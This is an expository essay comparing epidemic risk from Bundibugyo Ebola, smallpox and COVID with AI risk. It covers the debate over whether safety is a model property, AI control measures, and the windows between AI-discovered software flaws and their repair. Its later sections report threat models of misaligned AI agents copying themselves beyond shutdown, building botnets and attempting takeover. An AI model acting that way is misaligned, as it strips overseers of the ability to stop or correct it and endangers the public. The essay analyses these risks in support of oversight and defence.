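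The review calls the two groups early and late diagnosis, but the trial divided patients by the amount of virus, which can be high for reasons other than late diagnosis. *Filovirus Neutralising Antibodies* gives a more direct estimate, that the risk of death rose by about 11% with each day treatment was delayed. This estimate is less reliable than the comparison between drugs because patients were not randomly assigned to early or late treatment.

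Every participant in the trial received a drug and hospital care, while the 67% fatality for the outbreak as a whole includes people who died at home. Comparing that figure with the trial's 34% therefore cannot show that the drug halved deaths. However, *Effects of therapies for Ebola virus disease*, a meta-analysis that linked PALM to other randomised trials, concluded that both antibody treatments worked better than standard care alone.

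### One virus in two countries

In May 2026 the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda both declared outbreaks of Bundibugyo virus, a rarer relative of *Zaire ebolavirus* that has no approved vaccine or specific treatment. By 23 August, according to WHO's *Bundibugyo Virus Disease Outbreak* (2026), Congo had 5,584 confirmed cases and 2,680 deaths, a fatality rate of 48.0%. Uganda had 21 confirmed and probable cases and 3 deaths, a rate of 14.3%.

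Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, even with only 21 cases. If each Ugandan patient had faced a 48% risk of death, three or fewer deaths would occur in about one in 700 such groups. Differences in which patients were counted are a more serious concern. Fifteen of Uganda's 20 confirmed patients caught the virus before arriving, and people well enough to cross a border may have had milder disease. Uganda also traced contacts thoroughly, which finds mild cases that Congo would have missed. Care probably explains part of the gap, but these data don't show how much.

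Even within Congo, the fatality rate has varied widely. WHO (2026) put it at 68% in North Kivu province in late August, for reasons still under investigation. WAM's *WHO warns of high child death rate in DR Congo Ebola outbreak* (2026) reports that about 70% of infected children under five had died by November. Around two thirds of deaths were still happening outside treatment centres. The Straits Times' *‘Walking Ebola’ helps explain why Congo’s outbreak is so hard to stop* reports that a WHO official told reporters in July that patients who reach care have three to four times better odds of survival. That ratio probably exaggerates the benefit, because deaths at home often lead to a test, while people who recover at home may never be counted.

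The national fatality rate also rose over time. It was about 10% in early reports, 26% in mid-June according to WHO (2026), and 48% by late August. Many patients in the early counts were still ill and some died later, so the rate could have risen without the virus becoming deadlier. The latest Congolese figures, in Hürriyet Daily News' *Volunteers get Ebola candidate vaccine in trial* (2026), are 12,254 cases, 6,025 deaths and 3,387 recoveries. Deaths are 49% of all cases but 64% of the cases with a known outcome. The fatality rate for Bundibugyo therefore depends on the country, the date and whether cases without a known outcome are counted.

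Spread differed more than fatality did. allAfrica's *Who, Africa CDC Declare Uganda Ebola-Free After 42-Day Countdown* (2026) reports only five infections acquired inside Uganda. With 20 confirmed patients, that gives an effective reproduction number of roughly 0.25. Gavi's *How Uganda ended its Bundibugyo Ebola outbreak* (2026) reports that health officials had an isolation unit in Kampala admitting people within six hours of confirming the outbreak. They sent surveillance teams to the border the same day and set up mobile laboratories there within 24 hours. They then monitored more than 800 contacts.

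Uganda also had some luck. Its first known patient visited several health facilities over more than two weeks before anyone recognised the virus. Congo had a much harder task, with far more cases, armed conflict and about a million displaced people in Ituri, the province at the centre of the epidemic. In mid-August, its contact tracers were seeing 82% to 86% of known contacts, below the target of 95%.

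Congo's previous Ebola outbreak caused 64 cases and 45 deaths in Kasai province between September and December 2025, according to WHO's *ebola outbreak in africa*. The fatality rate was 70%, well above that of the Bundibugyo outbreak, but fewer than 1% as many people died. The Kasai outbreak involved the Zaire species, for which a vaccine, antibody treatments and suitable tests already existed, and it ended within three months. It was also confined to one health zone, so countermeasures don't explain the whole difference in deaths.

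### Smallpox and the loss of immunity

As with polio, the success of vaccination has made a return of smallpox more dangerous. The disease last spread naturally in 1977, and WHO certified its eradication in 1980. The United States had already stopped routine vaccination in 1972, and other countries followed. About two thirds of the people alive today were born after 1980, and very few of them have had the vaccine. Older people keep some protection, but how much is hard to determine because nobody has been exposed to the virus in decades.

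If smallpox has an R₀ of 5, which is within the usual range of estimates, the formula gives an R of 1 when 80% of people are immune, and the disease would barely sustain itself. If 15% are immune today, R is 4.25. These percentages are only illustrative. Governments hold vaccine stockpiles that would bring R down again once health workers had distributed them, so the danger from smallpox now depends much more on the speed of distribution than it did in 1970, when most people were already vaccinated.

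Mpox provides some indirect evidence. It is related to smallpox but usually milder, and the smallpox vaccine also protects against it. Human cases in central Africa rose in the decades after smallpox vaccination ended. Waning immunity is one likely reason, alongside better surveillance and more contact with infected animals.

### Deaths prevented by COVID-19 vaccines

Researchers have to use models to estimate how many people would have died of COVID-19 without vaccines, because nobody can observe it. Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022), in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, fitted a model of transmission to deaths in 185 countries and territories. They then reran it without vaccines and compared the death totals for the year from 8 December 2020.

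When the model is fitted to officially reported deaths, it estimates that vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths, with a 95% interval of 13.7 to 15.9 million. When it is fitted to excess deaths (all deaths above the normal level), the estimate is 19.8 million, or 63% of the deaths that would otherwise have occurred. Each estimate lies well outside the other's interval, so the intervals understate the real uncertainty. Both estimates also depend on assumptions about behaviour without vaccines. Governments might have kept stricter rules and people might have stayed at home more, in which case the vaccines prevented fewer deaths than the model suggests. Even if the true figure were much lower, vaccines would still have saved millions of lives.

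The benefit was unequal. In the poorer countries eligible for donated doses through COVAX, the international vaccine-sharing scheme, vaccination prevented 41% of expected deaths. COVAX aimed to cover 20% of each country's population by the end of 2021 and WHO aimed for 40%, but supplies fell short of both targets. Watson and colleagues estimate that in low-income countries, meeting the 20% target would have prevented 45% more deaths than vaccination actually did, and meeting the 40% target would have prevented 111% more. Although vaccines existed throughout 2021, COVID-19 was as deadly for many people in those countries as it would have been without a vaccine.

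### From an existing countermeasure to an available one

Before patients can benefit from a countermeasure, people have to detect the threat, develop and test a countermeasure, manufacture enough of it, deliver it and persuade others to accept it. The Bundibugyo outbreak shows how long these stages can take, even when some go very fast. The dates below come from WHO, Akem and Oben's *Operational epidemiology of the early phase of the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease* (2026) and AP's *First vaccine designed to protect against a rare virus that causes Ebola* (2026).

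| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since first known symptoms |
|---|---|---|
| 24 April | First known patient develops symptoms | 0 |
| 14 May | Laboratory detects an Ebola virus other than Zaire | 20 |
| 24 July | First volunteer receives a new Bundibugyo vaccine in a safety trial | 91 |
| 27 August | Health workers in Congo start to receive Ervebo, the Zaire vaccine | 125 |
| 30 November | First volunteers in Congo receive the new vaccine | 220 |

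Detection was slow partly because Congo had prepared for a different Ebola species. The Harvard Humanitarian Initiative's *Update on Ebola Bundibugyo Outbreak* (2026) reports that the first samples tested negative for Zaire ebolavirus. Only further tests identified Bundibugyo. Patients also bled less often than in other Ebola outbreaks, so doctors could easily mistake the disease for malaria.

Manufacturing a vaccine was faster than testing it. The Serum Institute of India took 14 days to make the active ingredient for the first trials of a vaccine designed at Oxford, and by late August it had about 620,000 doses in stock. These doses could not yet protect anyone in Congo, because nobody knew whether the vaccine worked. The existing vaccine, Ervebo, was also unproven against Bundibugyo. On 17 August an international group released 70,000 doses of it from the emergency stockpile, 50,000 for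 health and frontline workers and 20,000 for a trial. Researchers started that trial in October to learn whether Ervebo reduces severe illness and death from Bundibugyo. Yeni Şafak's *DRC begins trial testing Ebola jab against Bundibugyo* reports that they expected results to take several months.

Delivering care depends on things like roads and ambulances. In late August, Congo had 1,308 beds for Ebola patients and about a third were empty, yet several units in Ituri were full and the newly affected province of Haut-Uélé had no standard treatment centre. A national count of beds would not have shown these local shortages. Indices that rank countries by preparedness have the same weakness.

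Acceptance depends partly on whether treatment is worth seeking. Joanne Liu, who led Doctors Without Borders during the West African epidemic, said many people there saw treatment centres as places to die because the centres had no proven drugs to offer. In October 2026, by contrast, people in Congo were coming to the Ervebo trial site and asking to join. Price may become the next obstacle. Doctors Without Borders has called for any approved Bundibugyo vaccine to be sold for no more than the cost of manufacturing plus a reasonable margin.

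### The cost of delay

Early in an outbreak, cases tend to double at regular intervals. If they double every *d* days, delaying the response by *t* days multiplies the number of cases by 2^(t/d). With a doubling time of 5 days, a three-week delay allows 21 ÷ 5 = 4.2 doublings, which multiplies cases by 2^4.2, or about 18.4. In that time, 100 cases would grow to about 1,840.

| Doubling time | One week's delay | Two weeks' delay | Three weeks' delay |
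|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 2.6 times | 7.0 times | 18 times |
| 10 days | 1.6 times | 2.6 times | 4.3 times |
| 25 days | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 1.8 times |

The bottom row is close to the Bundibugyo outbreak of mid-2026. Confirmed cases in Congo rose from 896 on 17 June to 5,584 on 23 August, doubling about every 25 days. This estimate is rough because laboratories were also working through a backlog of samples. Growth may have been faster in the weeks before anyone detected the virus, when there was no response to slow it.

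Deaths can grow faster than cases once hospitals fill up. Suppose that the invented Disease A, which kills 30% of untreated patients and 3% of treated ones, reaches a district that can treat 500 people. With 100 cases, everyone gets treatment and 3 people die. If delay lets the outbreak grow to 1,840 cases, 15 of the 500 treated patients and 402 of the 1,340 untreated ones die, a total of 417. Cases grow about 18-fold but deaths grow 139-fold, because the district can still treat only 500 people.

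The calculation overestimates the harm caused by delay if people start to protect themselves before any official response, as they often do when neighbours fall ill. It also stops applying once susceptible people start to become scarce.

### The 100 Days Mission

These delays prompted the 100 Days Mission, which aims for a safe, effective and accessible vaccine within 100 days of recognising a new pandemic threat. Its main promoter is the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), a partnership of governments and philanthropies that funds vaccine development. COVID-19 vaccines took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genome to the first dose outside a trial. CEPI cites modelling which suggests that having COVID-19 vaccines within 100 days would have saved more than 8 million lives.

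The response to the Bundibugyo outbreak missed the goal. Lurie and Kelland (2026), both on CEPI's staff, acknowledge in *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough* that no Bundibugyo vaccine had been approved by day 100, but point to progress. CEPI awarded funding for three candidate vaccines within two weeks, and the first volunteer received a dose 80 days after Congo reported its first case. That interval was more than twice as long in the West African epidemic, even though work on a Zaire vaccine had already begun.

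CEPI has an interest in showing that its investments paid off, but the dates are easy to check, and they suggest that vaccine design is no longer the slowest stage. Lurie and Kelland write that surveillance and contact tracing in Congo were too weak to support an effective vaccine rollout, and that CEPI needed another $128 million to keep its late-stage trials on schedule. By the end of November, more than six months after the declaration, the Oxford vaccine was only starting its trial in Congo, and Moderna was preparing to test another vaccine.

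Some funders have cut money for pandemic preparation while others have added it. In 2025 the US government cancelled more than $700 million for Moderna's bird flu vaccine, and that December CEPI provided $54.3 million to replace a small part of it. The government also ended its funding for Gavi, which helps buy vaccines for the poorest countries, as Business Standard's *Anti-vaccine sentiment threatens pandemic preparedness* (2026) reports. CEPI is asking for $2.5 billion in new money for 2027–2031. Norway and Britain together pledged up to $240 million in September 2026 (CEPI, 2026), a little under a tenth of the request.

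Aid cuts can also slow detection. *The cost of blind spots* argues that the closure of the US aid agency USAID in 2025 weakened outbreak surveillance, and gives the late discovery of the Bundibugyo outbreak as an example. The argument is plausible, but this outbreak is weak evidence for it, because conflict and initial tests for the wrong species could have caused much of the delay even without the cuts.

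### What remains a property of the microbe

Pathogens still differ biologically. A microbe's biology largely determines how it spreads between hosts, which cells it can enter and how fast it multiplies. It also largely determines whether an existing vaccine or test matches the microbe's proteins and, until resistance develops, how sensitive the microbe is to a drug.

Researchers can study such traits by holding the surroundings constant. Gale's *As recoveries rise, doctors are finally learning how Bundibugyo Ebola behaves* reports that in laboratory experiments, Bundibugyo virus multiplied more slowly in human cells than the Zaire species did, and ferrets infected with it lived several days longer. Results in ferrets may not hold for patients, and the researchers caution that early care may matter as much as the virus's biology. But unlike comparisons of outbreaks, the experiments are unaffected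 by differences between hospitals.

Some biological traits of a pathogen also limit how well a society can control it. People with Bundibugyo do not infect others until they have symptoms, which begin 2 to 21 days after infection. This gives health workers time to find and isolate contacts before they spread the virus, as Uganda did. These methods are less effective against SARS-CoV-2, even with a competent health service, because it often spreads before symptoms appear.

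A trait's effect can still depend on where the patient is. Doctors in Congo have called Bundibugyo "walking Ebola" because many patients can still walk in the early days of the illness. If there is a good clinic nearby, this slow progression gives doctors more time to replace fluids and try antiviral drugs before organs fail. But if the nearest treatment centre is a day's journey away, or people mistake the symptoms for malaria, patients have more time to infect others.

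## Whether danger can be assigned to an AI model alone

A microbe's danger depends partly on the society in which it spreads. Researchers disagree about how far the same is true of AI models. The answer affects what AI companies should test and how much effort should go into the model rather than the defences around it.

### The phishing example

In March 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI safety is not a model property* in their newsletter, now called AI as Normal Technology. They argued against the assumption that a developer can make the model itself safe, which they thought was so common among AI researchers that hardly anyone stated it.

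Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a malicious link or attachment. The email might tell an employee to open a document because a deadline is close, and an honest colleague could send exactly the same text. The harmful part is the attachment, which the criminal never has to show to the model. A developer could therefore prevent the model from writing phishing emails only by preventing it from writing any emails.

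Narayanan and Kapoor think this problem is general. Many outputs are harmful or harmless depending on how people use them, and a user can leave out the facts that would show whether the intended use is harmful. Without those facts, a model will turn away honest users, help dishonest ones, or both. They conclude that defences against misuse should mostly be outside the model, at the places where attackers use its output. Email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses already protect against phishing in this way, and they work whether a person or a model wrote the message.

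Making a model more truthful would not prevent its use for propaganda either. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research finding that true but misleading posts on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones did. A propagandist could ask a perfectly truthful model to summarise real news stories and then add misleading context separately.

Narayanan and Kapoor allow some exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so developers should train models to refuse such requests. Text that a model has memorised from copyrighted works is a similar case. They first listed intimate images made without consent as another exception, but withdrew it after a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether the person in the image consented. Many developers block all nude images anyway, and Narayanan and Kapoor consider that a worthwhile tradeoff.

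The correction weakens their general conclusion somewhat, because a crude refusal can be worth having even when the model lacks context, provided that few honest users lose anything important. Suppose one email request in 10,000 comes from a phisher. Refusing all email requests would turn away 9,999 honest users for each phisher. If one request in five for some other kind of output is malicious, refusing them all would turn away only four honest users for each malicious one.

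The premise that a model lacks the context to judge a user's intent is also weaker than it was in 2024. An AI agent that runs a whole phishing campaign handles the malicious page as well as the email, so it has more evidence of that intent. Attackers can still divide the work between several accounts or models. But a company that hosts a model can review all of an account's requests, which Narayanan and Kapoor themselves consider far easier than judging one request at a time. Nobody can do this when criminals run an open-weight model on their own computers.

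### O'Keefe's reply

In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model, and sometimes on the system built around it or the setting where people use it. Choosing between them takes skill, and O'Keefe thinks blanket statements ruling out either approach do not help.

The two titles contradict each other, but the positions are fairly close. Narayanan and Kapoor mainly describe what the danger depends on, whereas O'Keefe describes where people can best reduce it. They can both be right, as with the oral polio vaccine. Scientists made it by changing the virus itself, and the weakened strains are safer than the original virus in every country, but the harm they can still do depends on how many children are immune.

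A later paper gives a more detailed picture of the options. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment*, describe three places where a developer can limit what a model does:

- The training data, for example by leaving out hazardous material.
- The model, by changing its parameters or internal representations.
- The deployed system, by placing filters on what goes in and what comes out.

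Limits on a model's training data or parameters do not require anyone to guess a user's purpose. If a model has never learned a dangerous procedure, a criminal cannot get it from the model by hiding the reason for asking. Honest researchers cannot get it either, so this approach suits narrow and very dangerous knowledge much better than it suits a common skill such as writing email.

### Three layers of evaluation

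Several months before this exchange, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, had proposed a way to bring context into testing. They worked at Google DeepMind and borrowed from safety engineering, which had moved from checking components one at a time to studying how components and people interact. They divide evaluation into three layers and use misinformation as an example:

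| Layer | What evaluators study | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model, its data and its outputs | How often it produces false statements |
| Human interaction | People using the system | Whether readers believe the statements |
| Systemic impact | Society, the economy and the environment | Whether trust in shared media falls |

Evaluators can work on all three layers at once. Weidinger and colleagues call capability tests "critical, but insufficient". They also collected the safety evaluations of generative AI that they and their reviewers knew of up to 10 October 2023. Few of these covered human interaction or systemic impact. Three quarters tested text, four evaluations tested audio, and none tested video. The collection was probably incomplete, but a few missing studies would not change the overall pattern.

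Uplift studies belong to the scheme's human interaction layer. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper about disagreement among the people who label AI training data, cites the scheme as a reason to look beyond tests of the model. But McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, found that the safety frameworks of leading AI developers still focused mostly on what the model can do.

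McDermid and colleagues contrast this with older branches of engineering, where a safety assessment applies to a particular use. A humanoid robot in a care home has to limit its force when it touches frail residents. The same robot in a factory mainly endangers maintenance staff, who need to be able to switch off its autonomy before they start work. Some standards let engineers assess a component without knowing where it will go, but one of them had advised on such an assessment of an electric car motor and found it difficult. Engineers had to analyse every arrangement a car might use, such as one motor on the rear axle or one for each wheel, and a general-purpose AI model has far more possible uses than a motor.

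### Three claims that people run together

The debate often slides through three claims as though each led to the next:

1. The danger of an AI model depends on its context.
2. Tests of the model therefore cannot measure the danger.
3. Safeguards built into the model are therefore of little use.

It is hard to dispute that danger depends on context. It follows that a test of the model cannot give the whole danger, but the test can still put a limit on it. Suppose that a certain attack would expose a million people and would kill 1% of them, or 10,000, if nobody responded. The deaths that a model adds in an average year are then:

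**added deaths = increase in the yearly chance of an attack × 10,000 × u**

As before, *u* is the share of harm that the response does not prevent. The table compares a country with no response to one whose response prevents 90% of deaths.

| Increase in yearly chance | Added deaths, no response | Added deaths, 90% prevented |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 percentage points | 10 | 1 |
| 1 percentage point | 100 | 10 |

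If the model cannot help with any step that attackers find hard, it doesn't raise the chance of an attack, so it adds no danger in either country. We can know this without inspecting the hospitals. McDermid and colleagues describe how developers can use such a result in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. In an *inability argument*, the developer shows that the model cannot cause the unacceptable outcome in any realistic setting.

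A capable model is harder to judge, because its effect depends on how many attackers there are and how well society responds. A gain in capability that takes the increase from 0.1 to 1 percentage point adds 90 deaths a year in the country with no countermeasure, but 9 in the other. Capability tests are therefore most valuable where there is no countermeasure.

An inability argument depends on three conditions. The missing ability has to be necessary for the harm. A model's inability to write good emails would do little to limit phishing, because criminals can write their own. Testers also have to get the best out of the model, including with extra tools and further training, or they may mistake their own lack of skill for the model's. Finally, the model has to stay the same after testing. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations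 Break* explains that evaluators test a fixed version, so their findings hold until the developer updates it. A model that kept learning from its users would have no fixed version to test.

Narayanan and Kapoor's own assessments show how much capability can matter. In 2024 they reported that using open models to find security flaws automatically added little risk beyond what existing tools already made possible. By September 2026, in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, they thought AI agents might soon make cyberattacks widespread and called for urgent action. Society's defences had probably changed much less in those two years than the models had.

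The limits of testing do not show that built-in safeguards are of little use. A crash test cannot predict how many people will die on a country's roads, but seat belts save lives in every country. The real support for the claim is the premise that a model lacks the context to recognize misuse, which is strong for email but much weaker for dangerous procedures that few honest users need. Narayanan and Kapoor stopped short of this claim in 2024, when they wrote that training models to refuse was not useless. In their 2026 essay, they write more bluntly that neither changes to a model nor controls around it help against malicious users. That seems right for open-weight models, since anyone who has the parameters can train the refusals away. It is too strong for models that criminals can reach only through a company's servers, where they face refusals, monitoring and the loss of their accounts.

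### How far the comparison with pathogens holds

Risk researcher David Manheim argues in *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* that the differences between pathogens and AI matter more than the similarities. A pathogen attacks bodies, which change slowly and which medicine has long studied. AI systems can do harm through computers, infrastructure, the economy, courts and politics, few of which were designed to withstand attack. Manheim adds that health services have rules for reporting diseases and known organizations to receive the reports, while AI had neither when the essay appeared.

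One commenter objected that it makes no sense to call an analogy good or bad overall, because it works only for points that depend on something the two things share. Manheim largely accepted this for careful comparisons, such as the lesson from COVID-19 that acting early helps, but rejected general slogans such as "AI needs to be regulated the way biological pathogens are". The commenter's test is the more useful one. The claim that harm depends on the response requires fewer similarities than other comparisons do, because it needs only a hazard, people exposed to it and someone who can help them, and both fields have all three.

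A risk group can rate a microbe with a single number because the microbe causes one disease or a few related ones. A general-purpose AI model can help with phishing, for which there are good filters, and with other attacks for which there is no defence. One grade for the model would average over unrelated countermeasures, so it makes more sense to judge each kind of harm separately.

*Speed of change.* Microbes evolve, but a laboratory can usually rely on its knowledge of a species for years. Even so, the American grade for SARS-CoV-2 lagged years behind the vaccines. AI models change much faster, because developers update them often and users can adapt them further. A grade for an AI model that depended on outside conditions could therefore become wrong if either the model or the conditions changed.

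*Reporting and response.* Governments have become more active since Manheim wrote, but arrangements for reporting and response are still unsettled, at least in the United States. The Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* says nobody knows which agency should check whether AI companies keep their commitments. Congo's health workers knew whom to notify about an Ebola case, whereas mandatory reporting of AI incidents to Congress was still only a proposal in December 2026. Rob Wiblin wrote in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that the proposal might win large majorities in both parties.

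An AI model that can find security flaws can help an attacker, but it can also help a company repair its own software. Transformer's *The quest to build better defenses for AI risks* names two start-ups, XBOW and Harmony Intelligence, that build defensive systems of this kind. Withholding a model can therefore make an attack less likely but also weaken defenders. Biology has a limited parallel in vaccines made from weakened viruses, but locking up a dangerous strain does not usually deprive hospitals of a treatment.

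### When the AI system is the source of harm

In the phishing example, a person uses the model to cause harm, but an AI agent can also do damage that nobody asked for. Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 argument was mainly about misuse, and they thought it applied less strongly to accidents and other failures.

Countermeasures exist for this case too, and they roughly match those for an infection:

- **Shutdown:** The operator stops the system and cancels its passwords and access keys.
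- **Isolation:** The operator cuts its connections so that it cannot reach other computers.
- **Recovery:** The victims restore their data from backups, replace stolen passwords and look for anything the system left behind.

All three items on the list depend on response capacity, because somebody has to notice the problem, have the authority to act and know where every copy is running. If a hospital relies on the system, its staff also need a way to work without it. Retraining does not belong on the list, because it changes the model itself rather than its surroundings.

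Governments can sometimes order a company to withdraw an AI model. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, as Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) recount in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*. Informal negotiations ended the restriction within weeks. Such an order can work when one company runs the model on its own servers, but it cannot recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

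A system's own abilities can also weaken these countermeasures. An AI agent that is good at breaking into computers may be able to copy itself to machines its operator does not control, where a shutdown would not reach it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September 2026 that within 6 to 12 months, misaligned AI agents might create persistent botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Greater capability would then raise both the chance of harm and *u* in the product. Tests of the model therefore reveal more about this danger than about phishing, where better writing does little to defeat a filter that blocks malicious links.

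Such harm can also begin before a company releases a model. In their September 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. At that stage the main countermeasures are the developer's own. They now want more spending on *AI control*, meaning restrictions and monitoring outside the model, and expect it to achieve more than further work on the model's behaviour. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied to an earlier essay of theirs with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which rejects the idea that control is enough without alignment.

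### Resilience or limits on developers

In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a research organisation, STABL, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* and set out what they want governments to do. Aligning the model is only one of the many kinds of defence they favour. They write that societal resilience is the most neglected and must become central. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which would limit what restricting access can achieve. RAND (2026), an American research institute, also wants the central goal of AI policy to be resilience, meaning the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover.

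*One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) reproduces lectures by Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency. Christiano argues that AI companies should probably slow down now, until they and governments have the security and oversight to stop when it matters most. He thinks there is about a 50% chance of an AI takeover if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can, and that a swarm of AI systems could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027. Improvements to institutions that took ten years would come too late for an attempt that early.

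Amodei's proposals of 30 November 2026 also concentrate on developers. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* lists mandatory risk assessments, independent tests, government power to block unsafe models and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model helps to build its successor. Representative Greg Casar considers these proposals too weak and wants a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. But limits can be combined with resilience, as in a framework Anthropic published in June. It paired duties for developers with investment in withstanding biological attacks and cyberattacks, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide valuable time.

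The two sides disagree mostly about how much time there is, and testing a model can't settle that. The type of harm matters too. Scams and ordinary hacking happen often, so companies and police can learn from early cases and improve their defences. Transformer reports that this doesn't work for something like an engineered pandemic, where waiting for the first case could be disastrous. The case for putting resilience first is stronger for frequent, limited harms. For a catastrophe that has no countermeasure yet, limits on developers should come first, and governments would need to use the delay to develop a countermeasure.

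## AI-discovered security flaws and the time needed to repair them

AI models now find security flaws faster than people can repair them, and the danger of these models depends heavily on how quickly repairs reach the computers that need them. Researchers can measure how much time defenders have, because software makers date their fixes and investigators can often work out when attacks began. Nobody can measure this for an engineered pandemic or an AI takeover, because neither has happened.

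### From discovery to an installed fix

A security flaw is a mistake in software that lets an outsider do something the owner never intended, such as read private files. Someone who finds a flaw and wants it repaired reports it privately to the software's maintainers, a step called disclosure. The maintainers check that the flaw is real, then write and release a fix. Every organisation that runs the software then has to install the fix, often after testing that it doesn't break something else, and each computer keeps the flaw until the fix is installed.

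Those who find a security flaw usually wait before publishing its details. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the convention as 90 days after discovery or about 45 days after a fix becomes available, whichever comes first. The delay gives users time to update before attackers can learn from the details.

The *exposure window* is the time between a working attack and an installed fix:

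**exposure window = day the organisation installs the fix − day attackers have a working attack**

If the result is negative, the fix arrived first and the window is zero. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta makes a similar comparison in one of its AI risk thresholds. That threshold concerns models that can find and exploit critical flaws in popular software before defenders find and fix them.

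### One model and three organisations

Suppose a software maker releases a fix on day 0. Without AI, attackers would need 60 days to build a working attack, but a new AI model cuts this to 5. A bank installs the fix in 4 days and a manufacturer in 60. A water company runs the software on a controller that it cannot update and will replace after a year. Suppose also that an exposed organisation has a 1% chance of being successfully attacked on any given day. The chance of at least one successful attack over *W* days of exposure is then 1 − 0.99^*W*.

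| Organisation | Window without the model | Window with the model | Chance of attack without the model | Chance of attack with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 0 days | 0 days | 0% | 0% |
| Manufacturer | 0 days | 55 days | 0% | 42% |
| Water company | 305 days | 360 days | 95% | 97% |

The same model is harmless to the bank but dangerous to the manufacturer, at least for this flaw. It raises the water company's risk of attack by only two percentage points, because that company, the worst protected of the three, was already very likely to be attacked. The added danger falls mostly on organisations that used to repair flaws just quickly enough to avoid an attack.

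The bank is safe only because the fix came before the attack. If attackers had started a week before the fix was out, the bank would have been exposed for 11 days, with about a 10% chance of being attacked, and the manufacturer for 67 days, with about a 49% chance. Updating quickly would still have removed most of the risk.

### How fast attackers and defenders are

Attackers often exploit a flaw before a fix is released. Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, found that the first known attack came an average of 63 days after the fix in 2018, one day before it in 2024 and an estimated seven days before it in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

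Fast updating is still useful despite this average, which covers only flaws that somebody exploited and counts only the first attack on each. At least two groups exploited flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint software before the fixes came out in July 2025, and three more groups did so afterwards. An organisation that updated at once would have been safe from those three. Most flaws are never exploited. Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* puts the exploited share at 0.8% of flaws disclosed in 2025, up from under 0.1% in 2022. Rapid7 sells security products and has a reason to stress bad news, but its figures are consistent with Mandiant's. It counted 146 newly disclosed serious flaws under attack in 2025, compared with 71 the year before.

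Repair has become slower. The 2026 edition of the telecoms company Verizon's yearly data breach study covers November 2024 to October 2025. SecurityWeek reports that the median time to repair a flaw fully rose from 32 days to 43. Organisations fully repaired only 26% of the flaws that the US government lists as under attack, down from 38%, and the median organisation had 50% more of these flaws to deal with. Presumably the 43 days covers only completed repairs and the typical flaw stayed open for longer, since about three quarters of the listed flaws were not fully repaired.

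Rapid7 found that the median exploited flaw reached the government's list 5 days after publication. The median repair takes 43 days, which leaves an exposure window of more than five weeks, though this figure is rough because the two medians come from different sets of flaws. The 45-day convention also looks short, because at that median nearly half of the organisations that do update will still be exposed when the finder publishes the details.

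In Verizon's study, 31% of breaches began with an exploited flaw, according to Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026*. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that exploited flaws overtook stolen passwords and other credentials for the first time in the study's 19 years. Verizon's researchers attribute this more to slow repair than to AI, as CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* reports. Their data also end about five months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the model that made AI-discovered flaws a public concern. The figures therefore describe the repair system before such models had much effect on it.

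### Equipment that nobody can update

Repair times vary widely around the median of 43 days. A company that runs its own software on its own servers can fix a flaw the same day, and most phones and browsers update themselves. Routers and the devices that let staff connect from home are harder to protect. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports that spies target them because they usually lack the monitoring software that office computers have. Owners may therefore not know that an attack has begun, which leaves them no reason to hurry the repair.

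Some equipment cannot be repaired at all. The US National Security Agency (NSA) warned in December 2026 that the built-in components that check whether a device's software is genuine may be impossible to update after purchase. The agency advises owners to plan to replace hardware, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*. Until then, it wants them to isolate and monitor whatever they cannot repair immediately, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. Isolation leaves the flaw in place but reduces the number of attackers who can reach it, much as quarantine reduces the number of people exposed to a disease that has no treatment.

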